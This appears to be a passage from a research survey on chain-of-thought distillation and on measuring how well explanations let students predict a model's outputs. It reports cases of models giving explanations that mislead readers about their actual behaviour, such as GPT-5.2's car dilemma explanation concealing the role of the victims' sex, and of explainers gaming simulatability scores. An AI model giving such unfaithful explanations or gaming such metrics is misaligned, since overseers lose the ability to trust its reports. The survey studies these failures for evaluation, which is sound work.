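Researchers now mostly use text to transfer information between language models. A large model, the teacher, writes out its reasoning for each training question, and the researchers usually keep only the reasoning that ends in the right answer. They then train a small model, the student, to write the reasoning followed by the answer. A person could at least read this reasoning, unlike a list of weights.

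Several studies of chain-of-thought distillation reported that the strongest teacher wasn't always the best one, and called this the capacity gap. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, found that the earlier comparisons had measured trained students only against one another, and not against the same students before training. They added that comparison on five sets of maths problems and found that most of the students had got worse, so ranking teachers by these results mostly ranks them by how much they harmed their students.

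They then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers were at least 30 points more accurate than the students. With teachers of 14 billion and 72 billion parameters, training helped consistently on 11 of these tasks, and eight of the 11 showed some sign of a capacity gap. With two teachers that differed in the length of their reasoning, only two of ten tasks showed any sign of one. Where one teacher was much more accurate than the other, its students did as well as the other teacher's students or better. These are mostly single runs on small test sets, so the counts are rough.

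Students of the stronger teacher did better mainly because they had more reasoning to train on. The stronger teacher answered more questions correctly, so more of its reasoning passed the filter. When Kajitsuka and colleagues kept only the questions that both teachers had answered correctly, most of the advantage disappeared. The advantage therefore wasn't evidence that the stronger teacher explained anything better.

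### Content, length or form

Training on reasoning can make a large difference. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that a student model with 3 billion parameters scored 57.7% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, after training on full reasoning and 5.2% after training on the final answers alone. But the two kinds of training differ in several ways. The reasoning contains facts and methods, but it is also much longer, and it trains the student to write out its working before it answers, which gives it more computation for each question.

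The length of the reasoning a model is trained on seems to have little effect by itself. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 18 tasks, with and without reasoning written by GPT-3.5. The reasoning raised accuracy by more than 40% on all four maths datasets but lowered it on 11 of the 18 tasks, including sorting news by topic and judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. When they replaced the reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length, accuracy returned to about the level of training on labels alone, so the harm had come from the reasoning's content. In a sample of 100 errors that only the reasoning-trained models made, the reasoning was illogical in 57, missed the point in 18 and did little more than repeat the question in 23.

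*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) found similar evidence in models that were already trained. It compared longer and shorter versions of the same reasoning plan and found that length had almost no effect for most models.

The role of content is harder to assess, because reasoning can be wrong in its details and still be sound as a sequence of steps. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, separated the effects of details and sequence by damaging the reasoning in different ways. They trained a student model with 32 billion parameters on about 4,600 solutions to maths problems and averaged its scores over four maths tests.

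| Reasoning used for training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (student before training) | 56.7% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| Ending in wrong answers | 63.1% |
| Half the digits random | 64.2% |
| All the digits random | 2.7% |
| All the steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All the steps deleted, final solution kept | 49.5% |

Training on reasoning that led to wrong answers still produced about two-thirds of the gain, while shuffling the steps eliminated it. Small differences in this table don't mean much, since one of the tests has only 30 problems, but the overall pattern is clear. The student needed steps that followed from one another, even if they weren't correct. It was already good at maths, scoring 84.8% on one of the tests before any training, so it probably learned a way of working, such as checking results and going back after a mistake, more than any new mathematics.

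Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, went further and used reasoning about the wrong problem. They trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. The reasoning was a log of every square considered by A*, a standard search algorithm. Models trained on solutions alone solved 10.0% of new mazes. Adding the correct logs to the training data raised this to 79.9%, and adding logs swapped at random between mazes, so that each described the wrong maze, raised it to 83.3%. Models trained and tested on mazes with scattered walls solved 56.2% with correct logs and 89.1% with swapped ones.

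A swapped log contains no information about the maze it is paired with, so the improvement from 10% to 83% can't have come from an explanation of that maze. Swapping a small share of the logs lowered accuracy, but accuracy rose again as the share approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues take this to mean that consistency matters more than meaning. That would also fit the results for shuffled steps, because shuffling destroys the order of a solution while swapping leaves each log in order. The comparison is only rough, though, because the shuffling experiment used a capable language model and the swapping experiment used small models trained only on mazes.

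The content of explanations sometimes matters, and Zhu and colleagues showed that bad content does harm. In *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (2026), students did worse when the teacher always received the correct answer before writing an explanation than when it received the answer only for questions it had got wrong. Reasoning written to justify an answer apparently differs as training material from reasoning written to reach one, even when both end in the same answer.

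Training on more labels is the simplest alternative to training on reasoning. *LLM Rationale Distillation for Spacecraft Mechanism Health Monitoring* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to diagnose faults from sensor records. A version trained on 8,000 labelled records and no reasoning scored 0.868 on the main test, about 0.09 above the best student trained with reasoning. That version had an advantage, because the students trained on at most 2,400 labels. But one student trained on 778 pieces of reasoning and no separate labels scored only 0.375, and adding the labels and a second copy of the reasoning raised its score to 0.767. A gain credited to explanations therefore needs to be compared with what the same effort would have achieved with labels.

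### What a person learns about the complex model

People see the final simple model, not the confidence weights, and that model can be useful to them. After the smell experiment, the researchers showed experts the features that mattered most in the improved lasso. The experts recognised them as describing a molecule's shape and how charge moves across it, and began further studies. In the factory, the engineer received a list that included certain pressures and the time since the last cleaning.

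These gains measure how much better the simple models do on the smell and wafer tasks, not how well they explain the complex models. The simple model trained on true labels, and nothing in the procedure makes it reason like the complex model or even agree with it. The improved factory tree was right on 87.3% of wafers and the network on 91.2%, so the two could agree on anywhere from 78.5% to 96.1% of wafers. An engineer who wants to know why the network rejected a particular wafer could get a wrong explanation from the tree, even though the tree is now much better at the task. All the gain shows about the network is that its confidences contain information about which examples are worth learning from.

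A student's improvement can't confirm that the teacher's written reasoning describes how the teacher reached its answer, although written reasoning looks more promising because it seems to. If reasoning about the wrong maze trains a student as well as reasoning about the right one, as with the swapped mazes, then the improvement is no evidence that the reasoning was true, let alone that it matched the teacher's process. The student's own reasoning isn't reliable evidence either. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) checked the reasoning of models trained on artificial school maths problems. Invalid reasoning accompanied 0.5% of correct answers on problems with 15 operations and 31.6% on problems with 23.

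Reasoning that trains a student model well can also be hard for people to follow. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained student models on four kinds of reasoning for questions about overlapping events, such as where someone worked while also employed elsewhere. They also asked 100 people to rate the reasoning, with 25 people assigned to each kind. The long, unedited reasoning of DeepSeek R1 produced the most accurate students, but people rated it the least interpretable of the four and gave it 4.59 out of 5 for mental effort. Short traces that named the type of question and the relevant fact were much easier to follow, but students trained on them were less accurate.

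## Training a student with explanations and testing it without them

Confidence weights can make a simple model much better at a task without making it behave like the complex one. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, proposed a test of how well explanations help a student (the receiver) learn to predict the outputs of a teacher (the explained model), whether or not those outputs are right. One copy of the student trains with explanations and another without. Both then predict the teacher's outputs on new inputs without explanations, and the score is the gain in simulation accuracy from training with explanations.

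Attribution methods often disagree, so the researchers wanted a way to choose between them. In one comparison, each method marked the most important 10% of the words in film reviews. LIME's choices overlapped with the other methods' by only 11% to 16%, compared with 10% for words chosen at random. Even the two most similar methods shared only 49% of their choices.

### The protocol

Pruthi and colleagues illustrate the idea with an applicant who wants to predict a graduate admissions committee's decisions. She can study past applications and their outcomes. If the committee also explained each outcome well, she should predict future decisions better. A stock phrase about receiving too many applications wouldn't help her. She won't have explanations for the decisions she is predicting, because the committee hasn't made them yet.

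In the formal version, the teacher *T* gives an output *T*(*x*) for each input *x*. The student without explanations trains on pairs of inputs and outputs, and the student with explanations also gets an explanation of each output. Neither sees the true labels. The simulation accuracy of a student *S* is

*A*(*S*, *T*) = E[ 1{*S*(*x*) = *T*(*x*)} ],

where the part in braces counts as 1 when student and teacher agree and 0 when they don't, and E is the average over new inputs.

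The student is tested without explanations because they can give away the teacher's output. Suppose a method highlights the first word of a review when the teacher's output is "positive" and the second word when it is "negative". The highlights reveal nothing about the teacher's reasons, but anyone who sees them can name the output every time.

The protocol doesn't specify how a program should learn from marked words, so the researchers tried two ways. One uses the student's attention, a set of weights that control how much each word contributes to the student's internal summary of the text. The marked words become a target, with equal weight on each of them and almost none on the rest. Training then minimises

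prediction loss + λ · KL(target ‖ student's attention),

where KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and λ sets how much a mismatch counts. The other way gives the student a second task, which is to predict the words that the explanation marks. Its loss is

−Σ [ log *p*(output | input) + log *p*(marked words | input) ].

The two tasks share most of the network, so what it learns about finding the marked words can also help it predict the output.

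Pruthi and colleagues first checked that students could learn from good explanations, using film reviews in which people had marked the passages that supported their verdict. The student was BERT-base, a widely used language model. With 600 reviews, steering its attention raised its accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5%. The second task made no real difference with 600 reviews and helped only slightly with 900 or more. Accuracy fell as the researchers corrupted the human marks more heavily (a correlation of −0.72), so the score responds to the quality of an explanation, at least in this crude sense.

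### Seven attribution methods on film reviews

In the main experiment, the teacher was also BERT-base, trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and it reached 93.5% accuracy. The researchers compared seven attribution methods: LIME, five methods that rely on the teacher's internal calculations, and one that used the teacher's attention weights directly. One of the five was integrated gradients, which adds up how sensitive the output is to each word along a path from an empty input to the real one. Each method marked the 10% of words it ranked highest.

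There were also two controls. One marked random words, and the other was a trivial explanation that encoded the output by marking the first 10% of a review's words if the output was positive and the next 10% if it was negative. The table shows a selection of the simulation accuracies. The BERT-base students learned by attention steering. The BiLSTM, an older, simpler kind of network with no attention to steer, learned by the second task.

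| Words marked by | BERT-base, 1,000 reviews | BERT-base, 2,000 reviews | BiLSTM, 4,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 91.5% | 92.6% | 71.1% |
| Random choice | 90.6% | 92.4% | 75.8% |
| Trivial code | 82.8% | 88.3% | 77.4% |
| LIME | 91.3% | 92.6% | 77.1% |
| Layer conductance | 92.3% | 93.5% | 79.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6% | 93.6% | 78.8% |
| Attention | 93.9% | 95.2% | 78.1% |

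Attention did best with the BERT-base student. With 1,000 reviews it reduced the student's disagreements with the teacher from 8.5% to 6.1%, a δ of 0.72. LIME made no difference.

Attention also ranked first for BERT-base and BERT-large students that learned by the second task instead of having their attention steered, and it was among the best for the BiLSTM. Steering the students' attention therefore doesn't seem to be the only reason it won. But the BERT-base student has the same design as the teacher, so the teacher's attention may be unusually easy for it to copy.

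The trivial code lowered the BERT-base student's score by almost nine percentage points. It probably drew the student's attention to the opening of each review, regardless of where the useful words were. The student also couldn't use the code at test time, because the new reviews had no marks. If the student had seen explanations during the test, the same code would have scored 100%.

The BiLSTM results are less reassuring, because the trivial code raised accuracy by 6.3 points and random words raised it by 4.7, although neither contains any information about the teacher's reasons. Any second task seems to have helped this network train. The paper reports improvements of up to seven points for the BiLSTM with attention-based explanations, but random words alone produced most of that gain. Random words are therefore a fairer baseline for this student, and attention-based explanations improve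 on them by 2.3 points.

### More data and other students

Explanations usually help most when the student has few examples. Pruthi and colleagues also tested a question-answering model whose explanations link phrases in the question to phrases in the passage that refer to the same thing. They scored each student from 0 to 100 by how much the words in its answers overlapped with those in the teacher's. The best way of using the explanations added 7.9 points with 250 examples, 2.9 points with 4,000 and nothing with 16,000. In the test with human-marked film reviews, the gain from attention steering fell from 6.0 points with 600 reviews to 2.9 with 1,200.

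This decline is to be expected, because a student that sees enough of the teacher's outputs can eventually learn from them the information an explanation would have provided. But for the BERT-base student in the table, the gain from attention rose slightly, from 2.4 points with 1,000 reviews to 2.6 with 2,000. A gain is hard to interpret without the number of training examples.

The ranking of methods also depends on the student. The researchers compared rankings across four kinds of student and both ways of learning, using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of methods the same way and −1 if they order every pair oppositely. The average was 0.52, so two rankings typically agreed on about three pairs in four. Individual comparisons ranged from 0.28 to 0.89. Changing only the training settings of one student, such as its size and learning rate, mattered much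 less, with an average of 0.95. Pruthi and colleagues recommend averaging over a diverse set of students, which is sensible, though an average can hide differences between receivers. (LIME, which was mediocre here, came first on two common measures of fidelity.)

### Sending the student the whole teacher

An explanation could consist of all the teacher's weights. A student of the same design could copy them and predict every output correctly. The explanation would get a perfect score, although nobody would understand the teacher any better.

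Pruthi and colleagues raise this objection and offer two replies. They allow only explanations that people can understand, such as marked words. They also use students whose architecture differs from the teacher's, so the students can't simply copy the teacher's weights.

The reply about architecture is weak, because a student that has the teacher's weights can run the teacher on any number of inputs and learn from the outputs, whatever its own architecture. The BERT-base student also had the same architecture as the teacher. Restricting explanations to readable forms solves the problem, but that restriction has to be added to the score separately, as the limit on the number of variables had to be added to δ. Simulation accuracy can rank readable explanations but can't establish that they are readable.

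How much a readable explanation may contain depends on the model. In a footnote, the researchers accept the full set of weights as a reasonable explanation of a simple model, such as a linear one with few parameters. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, describe this as a trade-off. A classifier's full set of parameters would be an entirely faithful explanation but too complex for any user to understand, while an oversimplified explanation would be easy to understand but might mislead. They recommend testing people, and because people can't run millions of weights in their heads, the objection mostly doesn't apply to human students.

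### Explanations optimised for the score

If simulation accuracy measures the quality of an explanation, a researcher can also search for the explanations that raise it most. Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Scaffold*, did this with a method called SMaT. The teacher stays fixed, and a separate explainer with adjustable settings φ produces the explanations. Two optimisations are nested inside each other:

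- Inner: choose the student that minimises *L*(student, teacher) + β · *D*(student's explanation, explainer's explanation).
- Outer: choose φ to minimise *L*(resulting student, teacher) on other inputs, with no explanations.

*L* is the loss for failing to predict the teacher's output, *D* measures the mismatch between two explanations, and β sets the weight of that mismatch. Fully solving the inner problem for every φ would take far too much computation, so SMaT alternates between updating the student by one step and adjusting the explainer in the direction that would have made the student's next step more useful.

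The explainer combines the teacher's attention heads. A modern language model has many heads, each with its own attention weights for the same text. Researchers who use attention as an explanation usually average the heads or pick some by intuition, whereas SMaT learns how much weight to give each one. The teacher for film reviews had 48 heads, and most of them received a weight of zero.

The table compares the learned explanations with no explanation and with the best of five fixed attribution methods. In the third task, the student predicts quality scores for machine translations, and the measure is the correlation between its scores and the teacher's.

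| Task and number of examples | No explanation | Best fixed method | SMaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 500 | 81.7% | 84.8% | 91.5% |
| Film reviews, 2,000 | 84.8% | 91.5% | 92.8% |
| Images in 100 classes, 2,250 | 81.2% | 82.5% | 83.1% |
| Images in 100 classes, 9,000 | 85.2% | 85.9% | 86.0% |
| Translation quality, 2,100 | 0.746 | 0.812 | 0.816 |
| Translation quality, 8,400 | 0.789 | 0.864 | 0.856 |

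SMaT's advantage is large for film reviews when there are few examples, and small or absent elsewhere. These figures come from students trained alongside the explainer, so they don't measure how much a new student with a different design would gain from the same explanations.

An explainer optimised for a score can learn to raise it without giving better explanations. Fernandes and colleagues note that in earlier work, which optimised explanations that the student could see during the test, some explainers learned to mark only punctuation or very common words as a signal for the label. This is harder in SMaT because its students get no explanations at test time and its explainer can only reweight the teacher's existing heads.

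The results depend on technical choices, however. SMaT uses the sparsemax formula to turn the heads' scores into weights, which is why so many heads get a weight of zero. When the researchers replaced it with the more usual softmax on the translation task, the correlation fell from 0.863 to 0.744, below the 0.772 of a student with no explanations. Integrated gradients, one of the better methods in 2020, now made students perform worse. With 1,000 film reviews, students that used it scored 81.8%, against 83.4% for students with no explanations. Fernandes and colleagues suggest this might be because they passed on a score for every word, whereas the 2020 experiment kept only the top 10%. If so, the protocol measures the combined effect of an attribution method and the way its scores are presented to the student.

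The learned explanations also looked more natural to people. They matched the words people had marked in film reviews better than the fixed methods did, and three volunteers ranked them first for images. These results don't show that the explanations helped people predict the teacher better. Fernandes and colleagues also advise caution about judging explanations on simulation accuracy alone. Other researchers have since used the training technique for ordinary distillation. In *Good Teachers Explain* (2024), students that matched the teacher's explanations as well as its outputs improved consistently across architectures, even with limited data.

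### People as students

Pruthi and colleagues tried their protocol on 30 crowdworkers, divided into three groups. Each worker read 40 film reviews with the teacher's output and highlighted words, and another 20 without highlights, for which they had to guess the output. As in Hase and Bansal's tests, half of the reviews were ones the teacher had got wrong.

Workers who had seen random highlights guessed 75% of the outputs correctly, compared with 69% for attention and 68% for LIME. The differences were not statistically significant (the smallest p-value was 0.14), so this isn't evidence that random highlights are better. With about ten people in each group and a lot of variation between them, the study could have detected only a large effect. It also had no group without highlights, so it couldn't measure a gain over no explanation. Still, the best method for BERT-base showed no sign of helping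 people. As *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) notes, the automated test was not designed to reproduce the conditions of a human study, and its ranking may not apply to people.

The researchers suspected that people learn little from a fixed set of examples and would do better if they could try things out. Some of them tested this in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021), with 173 participants and models that detect fake hotel reviews. During training, participants guessed a model's output, then edited the review and watched the model's confidence change as they typed. Explanations appeared only in this phase, but participants could still edit reviews and see the model's confidence during the test.

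Being able to experiment didn't make explanations more useful for prediction. Participants who saw no explanations correctly predicted BERT's output 57.1% of the time. The groups with explanations scored between 55.7% and 60.5%, and none of the differences was significant.

The editing task showed a benefit that simulation accuracy had missed. The most useful explanation came from a linear model that Arora and colleagues had trained to imitate BERT. The explanation highlighted words by their weight in the linear model and listed the 20 strongest words for each class. In the test phase, participants who had trained with it reversed BERT's prediction on 31.6% of reviews, compared with 12.4% for those who had trained without explanations. LIME and integrated gradients gave no significant improvement. A person can push a model's output in one direction by knowing only a few of the words that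 influence it, but predicting the output requires knowing how all the influences combine.

Colin and colleagues found that explanations led to clear gains in people's ability to predict an image classifier's outputs. They recruited 1,150 people for three tasks and analysed data from about 240 for each. Participants studied five images with the classifier's outputs and heat maps showing the important regions, then guessed its outputs on seven new images without heat maps. They did this three times and could look back at the training images while guessing, so they had less to remember.

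In one task the classifier told huskies from wolves mostly by the background, such as snow or grass. By the third round, people who had seen no heat maps correctly predicted its outputs 62.9% of the time, compared with 84.1% for people who had seen heat maps from Grad-CAM, a common attribution method (δ = 0.43). A control group that saw heat maps of visually striking regions unrelated to the classifier scored 61.4%, so the gain didn't come merely from having something extra to look at. Some methods also helped people predict the outputs of a classifier that separated two families of leaves.

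None of the six methods helped with the third task, which was to predict when a classifier would confuse kit foxes with red foxes. Colin and colleagues think that heat maps show which parts of an image a classifier uses but not what it detects there. People can predict the husky classifier once they learn that the snow matters, but learning that the ears matter doesn't help much when both kinds of fox have similar ears. These results change the conclusion to draw from the crowdworker study, because people can learn from attributions if the model follows a rule that a heat map can reveal.

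### Language models as students

Some researchers have returned to this protocol with language models, which are now the most convenient students. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, trained a language model this way and found that step-by-step reasoning helped but attributions barely did.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, used a prompted language model as the student instead of training one. They gave the model 20 texts with a classifier's outputs and explanations, and asked it to predict the classifier's outputs on 20 more texts that had no explanations. The explanations they tested included attributions, written explanations, and lists of words describing patterns inside the classifier. The gains were small with three of the four language models.

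The likely reason is that the language models could already do the task. On several datasets, they reached a simulation accuracy above 70% from a prompt that contained only the class names, with no examples or explanations. The researchers had chosen the texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, so always giving the true answer would score 50%. To reach 70%, a student must also reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. The language model and the classifier evidently misclassified some of the same texts, which can be mistaken for an understanding of the classifier. Telling the language model to imitate a classifier generally lowered its score. Explanations helped most on a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the language models did worse on their own.

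Hiding the class names is one way to stop students from relying on what they already know. If a classifier sorts short biographies by occupation, "surgeon" might become "Class_0", and the student has to work out what that means from the examples. Poché and colleagues then tested an explanation that gave only the hidden name, pairing Class_0 with the concept "surgeon". It scored higher than every real method they compared it with.

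So cheating can raise the student's score even when the test inputs come without explanations. The trivial code of 2020 failed because it revealed one output at a time, so the student needed a new mark for each new review. A class name, however, helps with every new text once the student has learned it. Disguising the name wouldn't fully solve the problem, since a synonym or a description would reveal it just as well. Poché and colleagues recommend including this kind of leak as a baseline that any real explanation should beat, and choosing tasks that the student can't already do. Their language models had at most 15 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first. Stronger models might make better use of explanations, but they would also be more likely to know the task already.

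## Predicting a model's answers with its explanation in view

People usually read a model's explanation next to its answer, not as training for a later test. Many experiments therefore let the receiver see the explanation while predicting the explained model's answer. This takes no training, and any language model can act as the receiver. But the explanation may contain the answer, which is why Pruthi and colleagues removed explanations before testing their students.

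### When the explanation contains the answer

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, looked for a way to keep the explanations while correcting for this problem, which they call leakage. One of their examples is a multiple-choice question about what happens to marathon runners who push themselves too hard. The explained model chose "exhaustion" and wrote "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted". A reader can tell the model's answer from that sentence without seeing the question.

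Most explanations leak the answer, including those that people write. Hase and colleagues estimate that human explanations did so about 85% of the time on a set of common-sense questions, and about 97% of the time on a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They don't think leakage makes an explanation bad, but simulation accuracy doesn't distinguish an explanation that gives a reason from one that repeats the answer. When shown one system's explanations, the receiver correctly predicted 99.97% of that system's outputs on the second task.

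Their correction, leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), needs three predictions for each item. The receiver, a small language model called T5, predicts the output from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together. If it is right from the explanation alone, the item counts as leaking. The gain in each group is the share of outputs predicted correctly from both together minus the share predicted correctly from the input alone, and

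LAS = ½ · (gain on leaking items + gain on non-leaking items).

Suppose a loan officer predicts a credit model's answers on 100 applications, and 80 of the explanations leak.

| Group | Applications | Right without explanation | Right with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 60 | 80 | 25 points |
| Not leaking | 20 | 10 | 9 | −5 points |

Her accuracy over all the applications rises from 70% to 89%, a gain of 19 points. LAS is the average of the two groups' gains, 25 and −5, which is 10 points, roughly half the uncorrected gain. She did slightly worse with explanations that didn't give the answer away than without them.

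But the remaining 10 points come entirely from leaking explanations. Within the leaking group, LAS compares the officer's accuracy when she can see the answer with her accuracy when she can't, so the gain equals the share of items she previously got wrong, whatever else the explanations contain. A model that stated its answer in half of its explanations and wrote something harmless and irrelevant in the rest would still score above zero. Splitting the items limits how much leakage can raise the score, but leakage can still raise it.

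The test for leakage is also crude. "Her debts are four times her income" is a real reason, but the officer could guess from it that the model refused the loan, so the item would count as leaking. If there are only two possible answers, even an empty explanation counts as leaking half the time by chance. The non-leaking group contains only explanations that led the receiver to a wrong answer when it read them alone, so a poor result there is partly due to how the group was selected. Three of the researchers took T5's place for 600 items. They could name the answer from the explanation alone for 87 of the 214 items that T5 had classed as non-leaking.

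The last weakness is sample size. If 97% of 1,000 explanations leak, the other 30 count for half the score, and one changed prediction among them moves LAS by 1.7 points. The published scores have wide margins of error as a result. On the sentence task, human explanations scored 4.3 ± 2.0 points, and the best system scored 6.7 ± 4.5. Another system scored −15.8 even though the receiver predicted 93.7% of its outputs correctly, because its few non-leaking explanations tended to mislead the receiver.

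LAS is therefore more useful as a warning about raw simulation accuracy than as a precise measure. The warning also applies to satisfaction measures. When crowdworkers rated the explanations, leakage predicted their ratings better than anything else Hase and colleagues tested, and LAS did not correlate well with the ratings.

### Asking about a different question

Another way to deal with leakage is to explain one answer and ask the receiver to predict a different one. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this counterfactual simulatability. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. An explanation that only repeated "eagles can fly" wouldn't help the reader predict the answer about penguins, but a general rule would if the model followed it.

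A model's answers are often inconsistent with its explanation. GPT-4 answered that it would be hard to find a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that it would not be hard to find. The explanation was coherent and gave correct background, but it misled the reader about how GPT-4 would answer.

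Chen and colleagues measure two properties. Let *C* be the set of changed questions for which the explanation implies an answer, *h*(*x*′) the answer a reader infers for a changed question *x*′, and *T*(*x*′) the explained model's actual answer. Then

precision = (1/|*C*|) · Σ 1{*h*(*x*′) = *T*(*x*′)},

generality = 1 − average similarity between two questions in *C*.

An explanation could be very precise by implying almost nothing, and measuring generality reveals this. For example, "Humans do not consume meat" implies answers to a wider range of questions than "Muslims do not consume pork".

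In the main experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered yes/no questions that required several facts. Language models then wrote ten changed questions for each explanation, and people judged what answer the explanation implied. The judges could fill small gaps with common knowledge. For example, "Omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that the model will answer yes when asked whether pigs can use chopsticks, because pigs are omnivores. "Omnivores can eat meat" implies nothing about chopsticks, so that question would be dropped. About four in ten of the changed questions were dropped this way.

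Precision was only about 80%, on questions where random guessing would score 50%. Reasoning written before the answer did not do substantially better than a justification written afterward. Precision did not correlate with people's ratings of how factually correct and coherent an explanation was. The measure can at least detect very bad explanations, since precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2% when the researchers forced a model to justify the answer it had rejected.

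However, Chen and colleagues didn't measure how well people would predict the answers without an explanation, so precision doesn't show how much the explanations help. A reader who knows about birds and assumes that the model will answer correctly might reach 80% unaided. The reader's knowledge can also distort the score. In one of their examples, a model compares weights to explain why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and the changed question asks whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Even a perfect account of the model's reasoning wouldn't reveal what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

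### Normalised simulatability gain

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) added the missing baseline. The explained model reads a description of, for example, a patient, predicts whether he has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second language model, the receiver, sees the patient's description, the answer and a description of a similar patient, and predicts the explained model's answer for the similar patient. It does this once without the explanation, as the baseline, and once with it. Because the receiver sees the original answer both times, an explanation that only repeats that answer gives it no new information.

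If *A* is the receiver's simulation accuracy, the normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is

NSG = (*A*with − *A*without) / (1 − *A*without).

The denominator is the largest improvement possible, so an NSG of 1 means that the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means that they made no difference, and a negative value means that they did harm. The formula is δ in another form. The receiver's error is 1 − *A*, so the numerator is the fall in error and the denominator is the error before the explanation. Therefore

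NSG = 1 − (1 − *A*with) / (1 − *A*without) = 1 − δ.

For Gemma 3 4B, one of the explained models, explanations reduced the receivers' error from 29.6% to 18.8%, which gives a δ of 0.635 and an NSG of 36.5%. So NSG fits the 2017 definition of interpretability, with the receiver's error measured against the explained model's answers instead of the true ones.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including some of the strongest available at the end of 2025. The questions came from seven datasets of 1,000 question pairs each, on subjects such as heart disease, income, employees who quit, and moral dilemmas. Except in the moral dilemmas, the two questions in a pair described real records that differed in at most two features. Earlier studies often edited questions artificially, which can produce medically implausible patients. Five language models acted as receivers, and the table gives their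 average accuracy for six of the explained models. The last column gives the share of explanations after which all five receivers were wrong.

| Explained model | Without explanation | With explanation | Gain (points) | NSG | All five wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 10.3 | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 10.1 | 34.9% | 6.2% |
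| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 7.8 | 30.8% | 5.8% |

All 18 models wrote explanations that helped on average. The gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points, or an NSG of 11.0% to 36.5%, so the best explanations corrected only about a third of the receivers' mistakes. Larger Qwen models wrote more helpful explanations than smaller ones, but the proprietary models showed no such trend. More reasoning before the answer made little difference. For the Qwen models, the explanation written for the user was more useful than the full chain of reasoning, which was about five times as long.

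NSG varied widely by subject, averaging 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B had an NSG of −30.4%, so a receiver would have done better without its explanations.

Without an explanation, the receivers predicted too often that the answer would change, and part of the gain comes from correcting this. When the explained model gave the same answer to both questions, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without the explanation and 20.4% of the time with it. An explanation might have this effect even if it isn't accurate about the model, just by giving the receiver a reason to take the original answer seriously.

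A model could also game NSG. Mayne and colleagues suggest using it as a training target, but a model trained this way might learn to list its answers for similar patients, which would raise the score without giving any reason for the answers. Class names misled the language-model students of Poché and colleagues in much the same way.

### Explanations that mislead every receiver

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when all five receivers predict wrongly after reading it. In one dilemma, a self-driving car will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that, with equal numbers on each side, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, killing the men again. A reader who believed this explanation would have predicted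 that GPT-5.2 would continue straight.

This example is worrying because the sex of the victims seems to have mattered and the explanation hid it, but it doesn't seem to be typical. In the income data, changing race, sex or age did not make misleading explanations more likely, while changing education raised their rate by about half. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the problem is mostly that the models have trouble describing how they use the most relevant facts, rather than that they hide bias.

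The rate of 6% to 15% probably overstates how often explanations mislead receivers. The definition requires all five receivers to be wrong with the explanation, but doesn't require any of them to have been right without it. Some of these explanations may have failed to correct a mistake the receivers would have made anyway.

### Weak and strong receivers

Receivers that can already predict the explained model have less to gain. Without explanations, Qwen3-32B predicted 65.0% of the answers in Mayne and colleagues' experiment, and explanations added 11.9 points. Gemini 3 Flash predicted 79.4% and gained 4.8. Normalising doesn't remove the difference, because these figures correspond to an NSG of about 34% and 23%. (The comparison is rough, since Gemini 3 Flash made about a sixth as many predictions.)

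Hong and Roth found a similar pattern in their yes/no questions about a "robot". Explanations raised a weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger judge's by about 15. These gains are much larger than those of Mayne and colleagues, but the judges could decline to guess, so some of the improvement may come from guessing more often. The gains also depended on how the question was changed. Replacing a key term with a related one helped the weaker judge most in most settings, while changing words like "some" and "all" was among the most effective changes for the stronger judge. Explanations also helped people predict the robot's answers.

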